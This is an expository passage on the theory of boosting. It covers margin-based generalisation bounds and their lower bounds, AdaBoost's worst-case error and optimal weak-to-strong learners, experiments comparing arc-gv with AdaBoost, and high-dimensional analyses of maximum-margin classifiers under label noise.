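A classifier with error ε makes no mistakes on m examples with probability at most exp(−εm). Among K^N candidates, it is therefore unlikely that any classifier with error well above N ln K/m makes no mistakes on the examples. With ln K = 10, θ = 0.1 and m = 100,000, the main term is 0.12 instead of 0.34, ignoring constants.

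But the constants are large. Breiman's bound, as Gao and Zhou (2010) quote it in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, is about 4.9 for this example, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With ten million training examples, it is about 0.08. The values below also omit constants, so they are useful for comparing bounds but don't predict actual errors.

A bound on the minimum margin is also sensitive to a few difficult examples. Gao and Zhou remove this weakness with a bound that interpolates between the two earlier ones. Writing X for ln K ln m/(θ²m) and leaving out the terms in δ, they prove

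error ≤ p + order (√(pX) + X).

The proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with one that takes variance into account, because the observed share of a rare event varies little from sample to sample. The resulting bound is Breiman's when p = 0 and has the same order as the 1998 bound when p is a constant.

Suppose 1% of the 100,000 examples have margins as low as 0.01 and the rest have margins above 0.2. Breiman's bound has to use θ = 0.01, which gives 11.5. With θ = 0.2 and p = 0.01, the 1998 bound gives 0.18, and Gao and Zhou's gives 0.06.

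Breiman argued against margins because arc-gv, which maximises the minimum margin, had higher errors than AdaBoost in experiments. He thought the minimum margin should matter most because its bound was the sharper of the two earlier bounds. Gao and Zhou's bound is sharper than both and depends on all the margins, so a vote with a larger minimum margin can have a worse bound. They also point out that the average margin alone does not determine the error, since votes with the same average margin can have errors of 0, 1/3 or 1/2.

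In 2002, Koltchinskii and Panchenko removed the factor ln m from the 1998 bound by a different method, which uses Rademacher complexity. The Rademacher complexity of a class of classifiers is the highest correlation any member has with random labels, averaged over the labels. A vote's correlation with any labels is a weighted average of its members' correlations, so it can't exceed that of the best single classifier. The class of all votes therefore has the same Rademacher complexity as the class of weak classifiers, which is a second reason why the bound doesn't depend on T.

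### How good can a margin bound be?

Grønlund, Kamma and colleagues (2019) proved the first lower bounds in *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers*, including one that holds for every learning algorithm. For p = 0, their construction puts almost all the probability on one input and spreads the rest over about (ln K)/θ² rare inputs, each with probability 1/(10m) and a random label. There are few enough rare inputs that a suitable collection of K classifiers can still produce a vote with margin θ on the training set. But about 90% of the rare inputs never appear in the training set, so an algorithm can only guess their labels.

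With the numbers above, there are about 1,000 rare inputs with a total probability of 0.001, so the error is about 0.00045. In general, the error is of order ln K/(θ²m).

Their other lower bound is larger by a factor of ln m when p = 0, so it matches Breiman's bound. But it shows only that some vote with margin θ has this error, and a sensible algorithm might never choose such a vote.

Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, strengthened the lower bound for p above 0 and conjectured that it was the right answer. Larsen and Schalburg proved this for finite collections in November 2025. Writing B for ln K/(θ²m), and again leaving out δ, the best possible bound is

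error ≤ p + order (√(pB ln(e/p)) + B ln(1/B)),

for B below 1/e. The matching lower bound covers small constant values of p and θ and everything below them down to 1/K, unless m is exponential in a power of K. In the running example, B = 0.01 and the bound for p = 0 is 0.046.

The 1998 proof needs a large N so that sampling moves hardly any examples across the threshold θ/2. Larsen and Schalburg can allow more such moves because, if sampling moves many new examples across the threshold, it also moves a similar share of the training examples, and the two effects largely cancel.

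These lower bounds use weak classifiers that always output +1 or −1. A better bound is possible if the outputs are mostly close to 0, as they often are for the trees in gradient boosting. Suppose a vote has 1/θ equally weighted classifiers and, on each training example, exactly one is correct while the others output 0. Every margin is then θ. A random draw contributes 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is only about θ, and order ln m/θ draws are enough instead of ln m/θ². The refined bound that Grønlund and colleagues proved in 2020 accounts for this smaller variance. In this example it is of order ln K ln m/(θm), which is smaller than Breiman's by a factor of θ.

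### The l2 margin

For linear classifiers with feature vectors of length at most 1, the tight bound has the same form, with B = 1/(θ²m) and θ an l2 margin. It doesn't depend on the number of features. Larsen and Schalburg (2025) prove it in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, completing a line of work that Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor began in 1999. Their proof randomly projects the data into fewer dimensions instead of randomly sampling classifiers.

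The bound depends on the margin mainly through 1/θ². Gradient descent reaches a margin of γ₂/4 long before it comes close to the maximum γ₂, and at γ₂/4 its bound is at most about 16 times the bound for the maximum-margin classifier. The rest of the convergence is very slow and can improve the guarantee only by that constant factor.

### The worst-case error of AdaBoost

Many collections of weak classifiers are infinite, such as stumps, which can have any threshold. The bounds then use the VC dimension d of the collection. On m examples, the collection can produce at most (em/d)^d different patterns of answers, so ln K becomes about d ln(m/d). Breiman's bound becomes of order d ln(m/d) ln m/(θ²m), with one logarithm from the number of patterns and another from the number of sampled classifiers.

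Høgsgaard and Larsen almost removed one of these logarithms in 2025. In July 2026, Høgsgaard removed the rest of it for votes with p = 0, which settles the worst-case error of AdaBoost. If the weak learner always has advantage a, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error after ln m/a² rounds or more is at most of order

d ln(ma²/d)/(ma²) + ln(1/δ)/m,

and for some data and weak learners it is at least of this order.

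For m = 100,000, d = 10 and a = 0.1, the theorem requires 1,152 rounds. The table compares the main terms without their constants. Λ stands for ln(ma²/d), which is 4.6 for these values.

| Guarantee | Order of the error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Older bound for AdaBoost | d ln(m/d) ln m/(ma²) | 1.06 |
| Høgsgaard and Larsen | d Λ (ln Λ)²/(ma²) | 0.11 |
| Høgsgaard | d Λ/(ma²) | 0.046 |
| Best possible learner | d/(ma²) | 0.01 |

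The first value is vacuous because an error can't exceed 1. The term in δ is negligible here, adding 0.00005 for δ = 0.01.

### How the proof removes the extra logarithm

The argument behind the half-margin guarantee shows that AdaBoost's minimum margin exceeds a/2 after (ln m)/a² rounds. The rest of the proof shows that a vote whose minimum margin exceeds θ has a small error. Høgsgaard, who credits the idea of the proof to conversations with ChatGPT 5.5, bounds the probability that some vote is "bad", meaning that all its training margins exceed θ but its error is at least ε.

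Proofs of this kind compare the training set with an imaginary second sample, called the ghost sample, which is usually the same size. Høgsgaard draws only k = εm/2 ghost examples. A bad vote has a non-positive margin on all of them with probability at least εᵏ. The probability that a bad vote exists is therefore at most ε⁻ᵏ times the probability that some vote has margins above θ on the whole training set and non-positive margins on the whole ghost sample.

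In a ghost sample of the usual size, a bad vote might be wrong on only a fraction ε of the examples, and its margins on the rest could lie anywhere. In the smaller ghost sample, every margin is either above θ or at most 0.

**Counting the possible ghost samples.** When the two samples are pooled, every set of k examples among the m + k is equally likely to be the ghost sample, because all the examples come from the same distribution. The probability in question is therefore the fraction of these sets for which some vote has margins of at most 0 on every example in the set and above θ on all the others.

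**The Rademacher bound.** To count the separable sets, Høgsgaard bounds their VC dimension. Suppose that votes can separate j of the pooled examples in every possible way. If each of these examples gets a random sign, +1 or −1, then some vote has margins above θ on the positive examples and at most 0 on the negative ones. Subtracting θ/2 from each margin and multiplying by the example's sign gives at least θ/2 for every example.

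When we average over the examples and the random signs, the subtracted terms cancel because the signs have mean zero. So the votes have Rademacher complexity at least θ/2 on these examples, and by the argument above, so do the weak classifiers. But a class of VC dimension d has Rademacher complexity at most order √(d/j) on j examples, so j is at most D = cd/θ² for some constant c.

**Putting the counts together.** Sauer's lemma limits the number of separable sets to (e(m + k)/D)^D. The total number of sets of size k is at least ((m + k)/k)ᵏ. Since k is at most ε(m + k)/2, the probability that a bad vote exists is at most

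2⁻ᵏ (e(m + k)/D)^D.

This is below δ once k exceeds a constant times D ln(m/D) + ln(1/δ). Since k = εm/2, the corresponding ε is the error bound in the theorem, with θ = a/2. Only one logarithm remains because the proof counts sets of examples directly, without approximating the votes.

### Why AdaBoost cannot do better

Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert (2023) give the matching lower bound in *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner*. They construct a weak learner that has the guaranteed advantage on every weighting of the training examples but is otherwise designed to make AdaBoost perform as badly as possible.

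AdaBoost gives every training example a positive weight, so the weak learner can tell from the weights exactly which inputs are missing from the training set. The construction uses on the order of m/ln(ma²/d) equally likely inputs. As in the coupon-collector problem, the last few take many draws to appear, and with constant probability at least order d/a² inputs never do. On a fixed group of these missing inputs, the weak learner returns classifiers that are wrong slightly more often than right, so their vote is wrong on a constant fraction of the group. Dividing d/a² by the number of inputs gives the lower bound on the error.

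The weak learner must also return a classifier when the weighting is spread over many inputs, where these classifiers may have too small an advantage. In that case, it returns one that is right almost everywhere but wrong on another block of order d/a² inputs. If AdaBoost gives this classifier a large coefficient, the vote makes mistakes on that block. Otherwise, the vote makes mistakes on the missing inputs.

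The lower bound holds when a is below some constant, d is at least of order ln(1/a), and m lies between d/a² and exp(exp(d)), up to constants. The upper limit on m doesn't matter in practice, since for d = 10 it has more than 9,000 digits.

The same argument covers AdaBoost\* and any other algorithm that builds a weighted vote and always gives every training example positive weight. So maximising the margin doesn't remove the logarithm. A weak learner with advantage a guarantees a maximum margin of at least 2a. Raising the minimum margin from a/2 to 2a improves the upper bound by a factor of at most about 16, and the order of the worst-case error stays the same.

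### Removing the logarithm with several votes

In *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning*, Larsen and Ritzert (2022) had already found an algorithm with an error of order d/(ma²) + ln(1/δ)/m and proved that no algorithm can do better in general. The algorithm is slow because it runs a version of AdaBoost on about m^0.79 overlapping parts of the training set, or roughly 9,000 for 100,000 examples. It then takes a majority vote of the results.

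Høgsgaard, Larsen and Mathiasen (2024), in *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning*, describe two simpler methods. Bagging draws m examples from the training set with replacement, trains a classifier on them, repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. Larsen proved in 2023 that bagging AdaBoost is optimal with order ln(m/δ) repetitions. The other method divides the training set into five equal parts, runs AdaBoost on each and takes a majority vote. It needs no more computation than a single run on all the data. In the paper's pilot experiments, the five-part method tended to do best on large data sets and bagging on small ones.

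Høgsgaard and Larsen reduced the five runs to three. A majority vote helps because inputs missing from one training set are usually present in the others. If AdaBoost misclassifies an input x with probability P(x) after training on m new examples, then a majority vote of three independent runs misclassifies x with probability at most 3P(x)², because at least two of the runs must be wrong.

Now consider the inputs for which P(x) is about 2⁻ⁱ, and let q be their total probability. A training set contains about qm examples from this group, all with margins of order a. The margin bound therefore limits AdaBoost's error within the group to order

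(d/(qma²)) ln(qma²/d).

Since this error is about 2⁻ⁱ, q is at most of order i 2ⁱ d/(ma²). The group contributes about q × 2⁻²ⁱ to the majority's error, which is at most of order i 2⁻ⁱ d/(ma²). Summing over all the groups gives order d/(ma²), with no logarithmic factor.

This works only if the logarithm in the margin bound shrinks with the group. The older bound contains ln m, which would remain after summing over the groups. Høgsgaard and Larsen's bound has an extra factor that depends on ln ln(qma²/d), but the sum still converges.

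The guarantee for the majority of three, like the one for five, bounds the expected error over random training sets. It is weaker than the guarantee for bagging, which bounds the error with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Simple weak classifiers need fewer examples

The optimal rate d/(ma²) is for the worst collection of classifiers with VC dimension d, and the simple classifiers that people boost in practice can do better. For example, a stump on a single feature changes its answer once along the line, so the score of a vote with coefficients adding up to 1 changes by at most 2 in total. The score must change by at least 2θ between neighbouring points to give them opposite labels with margin θ, so a vote can switch labels at most 1/θ times. If θ = 0.1, votes with that margin can produce every labelling of at most 11 points, whereas d/θ² is 200.

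In October 2026, da Cunha, Larsen and Zou showed in *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* that this kind of count determines how many examples boosting needs. Let V(r) be the size of the largest set of points such that, for every labelling, some vote achieves margin r on all of them. (They call V(r) the γ-VC dimension and define it through edges, which is equivalent by the minimax identity.) If the weak learner guarantees edge r, bagged AdaBoost has an error of at most order (V(Cr) + ln(1/δ))/m for some constant C below 1. No learner can improve on V(r)/m in general, so the two bounds match except for the constant C inside V.

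V(r) is at most of order d/r², which recovers the general rate because r = 2a. *Boosting Simple Learners* had also bounded V(r) by (1/r)^(2 − 2/(d + 1)), times a factor that depends on d. For fixed d, this bound grows more slowly than 1/r² as r shrinks, so lower bounds of order d/r² can hold only if d grows as the edge shrinks. Such results therefore require d to be at least of order ln(1/a).

For stumps on F features, da Cunha and colleagues prove that V(r) is at most of order (√F/r) ln(F/r) and at most of order (ln F)/r². The second bound is the general one, because the VC dimension of these stumps is of order ln F. With 10 features and an edge of 0.01, the first bound is about 2,200 and the second about 23,000, ignoring constants. For weak classifiers that test whether a point lies in a box with sides parallel to the axes, V(r) grows like 1/r times a power of ln(1/r) when the number of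 features is fixed. Each leaf of a decision tree is such a box.

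## Do margins explain boosting's accuracy in experiments?

Margin bounds are usually too loose to predict actual errors, so the argument that margins explain boosting's accuracy depends on experiments. The best-known experiment uses the "letter" data set, in which the classifier must distinguish the 26 letters of the alphabet. With more than two classes, an example's margin is the share of the vote for the correct label minus the largest share for any wrong label.

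### Boosted trees on the letter data

Schapire and colleagues boosted C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%. After five rounds of boosting, the combined trees made no mistakes on the training set and had a test error of 8.4%. By round 1,000 the test error had fallen to 3.1%, although the combined trees contained more than two million nodes.

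The margins grew over the same period. At round 5, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and by round 100 none did. Boosting raised the small margins partly by lowering the largest ones. With bagging, up to half of the examples had a margin of 1, but many more than with boosting had a margin close to 0. A vote of 1,000 bagged trees had a test error of 6.6%.

Each of these figures comes from a single run, and tree size may differ between the two methods. Within the boosting run, the margins and the number of trees increased together, so the falling test error could be due to either. A better test would vary the margins while holding everything else fixed.

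### Larger minimum margins, higher errors

Breiman tested the margin explanation with arc-gv, which differs from AdaBoost only in its coefficients and converges to the maximum margin. According to Reyzin and Schapire's *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity* (2006), Breiman ran both algorithms for 100 rounds with the tree-learning program CART and pruned every tree to the same number of leaves. With 16 leaves, arc-gv had larger margins across the whole distribution but higher test error in almost every case. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was "not complete".

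Grove and Schuurmans (1998), in *Boosting in the Limit*, controlled the comparison more tightly. They ran AdaBoost, kept its classifiers and recomputed only the coefficients, using a linear programme that maximises the minimum margin. The resulting vote, LP-AdaBoost, always had a larger minimum margin than AdaBoost's, but a higher test error on most data sets. Both votes use the same classifiers, so differences in the trees can't explain the result.

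However, maximising the minimum margin can lower most of the other margins. Suppose classifier A is wrong only on the last of 100 examples, B is wrong on about half of the other 99, and C is wrong on the rest of those 99. With coefficients of 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275, the last example has a margin of 0.1 and the other 99 have margins of 0.45. The linear programme chooses equal coefficients, which raises the last example's margin to 1/3 but lowers the other 99 margins to the same value.

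The experiment is therefore evidence against the minimum margin as the explanation, but not against the whole distribution of margins. Explanations based on averaging also remain possible, because solutions to linear programmes tend to have many zero coefficients, so LP-AdaBoost may average over fewer trees than AdaBoost.

### Were arc-gv's trees more complex?

Breiman's result is harder to reconcile with margins, because arc-gv's whole margin distribution was higher in his experiment. Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment with 16-leaf trees on five data sets: breast cancer diagnoses, radar signals from the ionosphere, gene sequences (splice), and two pairs of handwritten digits. They needed 500 rounds before arc-gv's margins were clearly larger. The table gives averages over ten random splits into training and test data, with AdaBoost's value first and arc-gv's second. Depth is the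 number of tests on a tree's longest branch.

| Data set | Test error (%) | Minimum margin | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

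Arc-gv had the higher error on every data set. The largest difference, on ionosphere, is also one of the least reliable, because each test set had only 36 examples and the difference amounts to about 1.5 mistakes per split. The digit test sets had 5,000 examples each, and on 1s and 7s arc-gv made about 40 more mistakes per split.

Arc-gv's trees were also deeper, although they had the same number of leaves. A deep branch applies many tests, so it can single out a few training examples. Reyzin and Schapire argue that the result doesn't contradict the margin bounds, because the bounds depend on the complexity of the weak classifiers as well as on the margins. As a direct check, they measured how much worse the individual trees did on test data than on training data. The gap was larger for arc-gv on all five data sets, for example 4.1 percentage points against 3.7 on 4s and 9s.

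The evidence is weakest for 1s and 7s. There the depths are almost equal and the gaps are 2.0 and 1.9 points, yet arc-gv's error is nearly double AdaBoost's.

The number of possible trees, K, doesn't explain arc-gv's errors either. The digit images have 196 pixels with four levels of brightness, so each of a tree's 15 tests is one of 588. The choice of tests and leaf labels contributes about 107 to ln K. Trees with 16 leaves can have 9.7 million shapes, which add at most 16. Even if AdaBoost used a single shape and arc-gv used all of them, arc-gv's ln K would be only 15% larger, and on both pairs of digits its larger minimum margin would cancel the effect on ln K/θ². If depth is the reason for arc-gv's errors, it must matter in a way that K doesn't measure.

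Reyzin and Schapire also measured the error of the individual trees, and the results suggest a different reason. On 1s and 7s, arc-gv's trees were better than AdaBoost's, with an average test error of 2.6% against 5.6%. But voting reduced arc-gv's error only to 1.76%, while it reduced AdaBoost's to 0.96%. Arc-gv's trees probably make many of the same mistakes. A minimum margin of 0.95 means that at least 97.5% of the vote is correct on every training example, so the trees hardly ever disagree on the training set.

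### The same test with stumps

Decision stumps all have the same shape, which removes depth as a factor. Reyzin and Schapire ran both algorithms for 100 rounds with stumps and averaged the results over 100 trials. The table again gives AdaBoost's value first.

| Data set | Test error (%) | Minimum margin | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.29 / 4.15 | −0.06 / −0.01 | 0.27 / 0.07 |
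| Ionosphere | 9.58 / 10.27 | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.09 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.10 / 1.12 | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.14 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 6.28 / 6.38 | −0.07 / −0.02 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
| Splice | 6.79 / 7.22 | −0.07 / −0.01 | 0.21 / 0.06 |

Arc-gv usually had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had much larger margins on average and a slightly lower error on four of the five data sets. This agrees with the view that the whole distribution of margins matters. But the errors were very close even though the average margins differed by a factor of two to four, so the average margin is a poor predictor of error too.

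The stump experiment also can't settle Breiman's challenge. Settling it would require weak classifiers of fixed complexity that give arc-gv larger margins than AdaBoost across the whole distribution. If arc-gv still had the higher error, that would be strong evidence against the margin explanation. Reyzin and Schapire tried other weak classifiers of fixed complexity, but AdaBoost had the larger average margin every time. They suggest that arc-gv may be unable to increase margins across the whole distribution without using more complex classifiers.

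### From the minimum to the whole distribution

If a few small margins matter less than the rest, a measure of margins needs a rule for how many examples to disregard. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011), in *A Refined Margin Analysis for Boosting Algorithms via Equilibrium Margin*, use a bound to choose that number. For each q, let θ(q) be the largest value such that at most a fraction q of the training examples have margins at or below it. Disregarding more examples raises θ(q), but the bound then counts those examples as possible mistakes.

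Apart from a small extra term, the bound for a given q is the error p, at least as large as q, that solves

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = u.

The left-hand side is the relative entropy between two coins with biases q and p. The quantity u grows with ln K and shrinks as θ(q) or the number of training examples grows. The equilibrium margin is θ(q) for the q that gives the lowest bound. When q = 0, θ(q) is the minimum margin, so Breiman's bound corresponds to a choice of q that often does not give the lowest bound.

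In benchmark experiments by Wang and colleagues, AdaBoost usually had a larger equilibrium margin and a lower test error than LP-AdaBoost. The bound suggests this pattern, but Wang and colleagues devised the equilibrium margin after Grove and Schuurmans had published their result, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it in advance.

The bound is also much higher than the errors that boosting achieves. In the earlier example, 99% of the 100,000 training examples have margins above 0.2. If those margins are only just above 0.2, the equilibrium margin is 0.2 and the bound on the error, with all its constants, is about 40%.

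Gao and Zhou's bound, which Høgsgaard and Larsen say is often called the k-th margin bound, makes a similar trade-off. Neither bound shows that the minimum margin is always irrelevant. Liang and Sur (2022) prove in *A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-ℓ1-Norm Interpolated Classifiers* that the maximum ℓ1 margin drives boosting's test error in certain models of random data.

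### Boosting as fitting probabilities

In 2000, Jerome Friedman, Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani offered an explanation without margins, known as the statistical view. Suppose that an example with description x has label +1 with probability P. The expected exponential loss of a score F is then

P exp(−F) + (1 − P) exp(F),

which is lowest at F = ½ ln(P/(1 − P)). The score is therefore an estimate of half the log-odds of the label. For P = 0.8, the best score is 0.69. On this view boosting is a form of logistic regression whose features are the weak classifiers, and Friedman and colleagues used it to derive LogitBoost, which minimises the logistic loss instead.

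The statistical view explains why it makes sense to minimise the exponential loss. Other researchers proved that boosting with suitable regularisation, such as early stopping, approaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows. But Wang and colleagues object that such results concern unlimited data and don't explain why boosting does well on small samples. They also argue that the statistical view leaves boosting's resistance to overfitting largely unexplained.

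On separable data, for example, the scores keep growing, so the probabilities they imply approach 0 or 1 whatever the true value of P. Under the statistical view, this is a reason to stop. Yet accuracy often continues to improve, as it did for gradient descent while the validation loss was rising.

In 2008, David Mease and Abraham Wyner tested the practical advice that follows from the statistical view, using simulated data with known true probabilities. The advice includes using stumps when the best decision boundary comes from adding up functions of single features, but in their simulations larger trees could beat stumps even then. Stopping early and shrinking the steps, both recommended to prevent overfitting, did not reliably help and sometimes did harm. These results are evidence against the advice, but they do not affect the formula for the best score, which follows from algebra. They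 suggest that boosting can classify well for reasons unrelated to how well it estimates probabilities.

### Boosting as averaging

In *Arcing classifiers*, Breiman attributed boosting's accuracy to adaptive resampling, which means training each new classifier on samples that favour the examples with the most past mistakes. As evidence, he devised arc-x4, which weights an example with k past mistakes by 1 + k⁴ and gives every classifier one vote. It did about as well as AdaBoost, so the exponential loss can't be essential. Margins could still matter, because arc-x4 also concentrates on the examples with the smallest margins. After t rounds of equal votes, an example with k mistakes has a margin of 1 − 2k/t.

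Breiman also argued that boosting mainly reduces variance, the part of the error that comes from chance differences between training sets. Averaging many trees reduces variance, and bagging works best when it is large. Schapire and colleagues tested Breiman's claim about boosting on ringnorm, one of his artificial data sets. Boosting stumps cut the error from 40.6% to 12.2%, while the variance, by Breiman's definition, rose from 6.7% to 8.0%. They didn't check whether the rise was statistically significant, but a fall in variance can't explain the improvement.

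In a later version of the averaging account, Wyner, Mease and two colleagues argued in 2017 that AdaBoost and random forests (votes of randomised trees) both succeed by averaging many classifiers that fit the training data completely, including the mislabelled examples. They said that averaging limits the errors caused by each mislabelled example to a small region around it.

Suppose, for example, that there are three independent features, and three trees all fit the same mislabelled point, each by cutting out a thin slab around it along a different feature. If each slab contains 10% of new examples, fitting that point makes each tree wrong on 10% of them. The majority vote still fits the wrong label, because the point lies in all three slabs, but it is wrong on only the 2.8% of new examples that fall in at least two slabs.

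Every training margin in this example is 1, both for a single tree and for the vote of three, so margins can't explain the improvement. But the example fits random forests better than AdaBoost, because a tree that fits all the training data has edge 1 and would stop AdaBoost. For AdaBoost, Wyner and colleagues have to argue that a long block of rounds acts like a single tree. On that account, a longer run averages over more blocks, but it can also raise the margins, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart by changing the number of rounds.

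Averaging doesn't always limit overfitting. Schapire and colleagues show this with weak classifiers that each give one label at a single point and the opposite label everywhere else. For each of m training examples, they use one such classifier that singles out that example and labels it correctly, and a constant classifier that always predicts that example's label. An equal vote of these 2m classifiers gets every training example right by two votes but is tied everywhere else, so it gives no information about the labels of new examples. Every margin is only 1/m, so in this case the margins correctly indicate poor generalisation.

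## How well does the maximum-margin classifier predict in high dimensions and with noisy labels?

Margin bounds hold for every distribution of examples, but for some distributions the error of the maximum-margin classifier has an exact formula. The standard model has m independent examples, each with p independent standard normal features. The true weight vector w\* has length 1, and an example with features x is labelled +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w\*·x)). Because the labels are noisy, even w\* misclassifies roughly a third of new examples.

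### When features and examples grow together

In the proportional regime, m and p both grow without limit while their ratio ψ = p/m stays fixed. The maximum margin and the test error then converge to fixed values, and the formulas for these values are already accurate for a few hundred examples.

The data become separable only when ψ exceeds a threshold. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that this threshold is 1/2 for purely random labels. It is lower, around 0.43, for the logistic labels above because they partly follow a linear rule.

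Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, derive the l2 margin and the test error above the threshold. Suppose w has length 1 and w·w\* = c. The value of z for a random example is then cT + √(1 − c²)Z, where T is the label times w\*·x and Z is independent standard normal noise. If we fixed w before seeing the data, the mean squared amount by which z falls short of a target κ would be

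S(κ, c) = E[max(0, κ − cT − √(1 − c²)Z)²].

But training chooses w after seeing the data, so it can use the p − 1 directions perpendicular to w\* to fit individual examples. Montanari and colleagues use a comparison inequality for Gaussian processes to show that these directions can make up a mean squared shortfall of up to ψ(1 − c²). A margin of κ is therefore achievable if S(κ, c) ≤ ψ(1 − c²) for some c. The largest such κ is the maximum margin γ₂, and the test error is the probability that cT + √(1 − c²)Z ≤ 0 at the corresponding c.

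For random labels, T is standard normal, so S(0, c) = 1/2 for every c. The condition then first holds at ψ = 1/2 with c = 0, which is Cover's result.

For the logistic labels, the formulas give roughly these values:

| p/m | Maximum l2 margin | Test error | √ψ/γ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 0 | 44% | Very large |
| 1 | 0.53 | 45% | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.77 | 47% | 1.1 |

The last column shows a classical margin bound on the error, without its constant factor of 4. The bound is always above 1, so it gives no information about the error, and it falls while the error rises. Montanari and colleagues also found larger margins alongside higher errors in simulations with 800 features.

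Most of the margin comes from fitting noise. With p = m and purely random labels, the maximum margin is still 0.47, although the test error is 50%.

In this model, adding features also makes the true rule harder to learn, because w\* is spread over all of them. Montanari and colleagues therefore also study labels that depend on 800 features, with the classifier trained on the first p features. With 400 examples, the test error falls until p = 800 and then rises, while the margin increases throughout. A larger margin can therefore come with lower or higher error, depending on whether the added features are relevant.

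### The l1 margin and boosting

Liang and Sur solve the corresponding problem for the l1 margin, which shrinks like 1/√p and so converges to a constant κ₁ when multiplied by √p. The solution is determined by three equations in three unknowns: the component c₁ of w along w\*, the length c₂ of the rest of w, and a cut-off that sets small weights to zero and shrinks the others. The test error is the probability that c₁T + c₂Z < 0, so it depends only on c₁/c₂.

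With 400 examples and up to 2,400 features, the simulated margins and errors agreed closely with the theory. Replacing the normally distributed features with random values of ±1, which are what typical weak classifiers output, made little difference.

Boosting with suitably small steps reaches a fraction 1 − ε of the maximum l1 margin after about

(12ψ/κ₁²) × m(ln m)²/ε²

rounds. Since κ₁ is at least γ₂, the table gives an upper limit of about 22 million rounds for 400 examples, 1,600 features and ε = 0.1. This number is sufficient but may not be necessary. The ratio ψ/κ₁² falls as ψ grows, so the guarantee improves with more features.

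Liang and Sur also bound the number of features that boosting uses by the time it first separates the data. The bound is (12/κ₁²)p(ln p)². With p = 1,000 features, this is below p only if κ₁ exceeds 24, so the bound is weak evidence that boosting finds sparse classifiers in this setting. Their initial simulations suggest that no single norm is best for all data.

### When does an l1 bias help?

The l1 norm favours weight vectors with few large entries, so it should help when only a few features matter. Chinot, Kuchelmeister and colleagues (2021), in *AdaBoost and robust one-bit compressed sensing*, study labels that equal the sign of w\*·x, except that an adversary may flip k of them. The l1 norm of w\* is at most √s, as it is for s equal nonzero weights. With normal features, AdaBoost with small steps disagrees with w\* on a fraction of new examples of order

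((s + k)/m)^(1/3),

up to powers of ln p. The number of features enters only through a logarithm, so AdaBoost can predict well even when p is much larger than m. But k/m has to tend to zero for the error to vanish.

The exponent 1/3 is disappointing because, without noise, the best methods for s relevant features reach an error of order s ln p/m. *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers* (Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang, 2022) proves that the maximum-margin classifier cannot improve on this exponent, even with no flipped labels and an exactly sparse w\*. Cutting its error tenfold takes about a thousand times as many examples, compared with about ten times for the best methods.

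A rough calculation explains the exponent. Start from w\* and try to raise every z to at least ε.

1. About 0.8εm examples lie within ε of the true boundary, and each falls short by an amount of order ε.
2. Small weights on irrelevant features can make up the shortfalls. Their l1 norm has to be about ε√(εm)/√Λ, where Λ = ln(p/(εm)).
3. Raising ε increases the margin until these extra weights have about the same l1 norm as w\*. This happens when ε³ is about ‖w\*‖₁²Λ/m.
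4. The extra weights have l2 length of about ε/√Λ and turn w away from w\* by about that angle. The error is the angle divided by π, so it is of order (‖w\*‖₁²/(m√Λ))^(1/3).

The closest of the m examples lies only about 1/m from the true boundary, so w\* has a tiny margin. Maximising the margin moves the classifier away from w\* to increase its distance from a few examples near the boundary.

If a constant fraction of the labels are wrong, many examples fall short by an amount of order 1, however large m is. The extra weights then have length of order 1/√ln(p/m), and Stojanovic and colleagues prove that the error has the same order. The error tends to zero if p grows fast enough. This is an example of benign overfitting, in which the classifier fits every wrong label but still approaches the true rule. But the convergence is extremely slow. With p = m², halving the error requires going from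 1,000 examples to 10¹².

A weaker preference for sparsity than the l1 norm's can improve prediction. *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias* (Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) studies maximum margins in l_q norms with q between 1 and 2. The l1 norm concentrates the fitted noise on relatively few features, where it strongly affects new predictions. The l2 norm spreads the noise thinly but gives the relevant feature too little weight. With one relevant feature, about m² features and q slightly above 1, the error is of order 1/√m up to logarithmic factors. However, the theorem requires q − 1 to be at least a constant times 1/ln ln p, and 1/ln ln p is not small for realistic data (it is about 0.38 for p = one million features).

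### Random flips that defeat convex boosters

Label noise can also do harm when the data are not separable and there are only two features. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved this in 2008 for a broad class of boosters that reduce a convex loss by coordinate descent. For every such booster and every rate of random label flips, they construct a data set that the booster learns perfectly without the flips but classifies no better than guessing with them.

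The following data use their construction. Two weak classifiers output confidence values, the true label is always +1, and one in ten copies of each point has the wrong label. The last column gives the true label times the score at the minimum of the exponential loss.

| Output of h₁ | Output of h₂ | Copies | Value at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.57 |
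| 0.05 | −0.05 | 20 | −0.04 |

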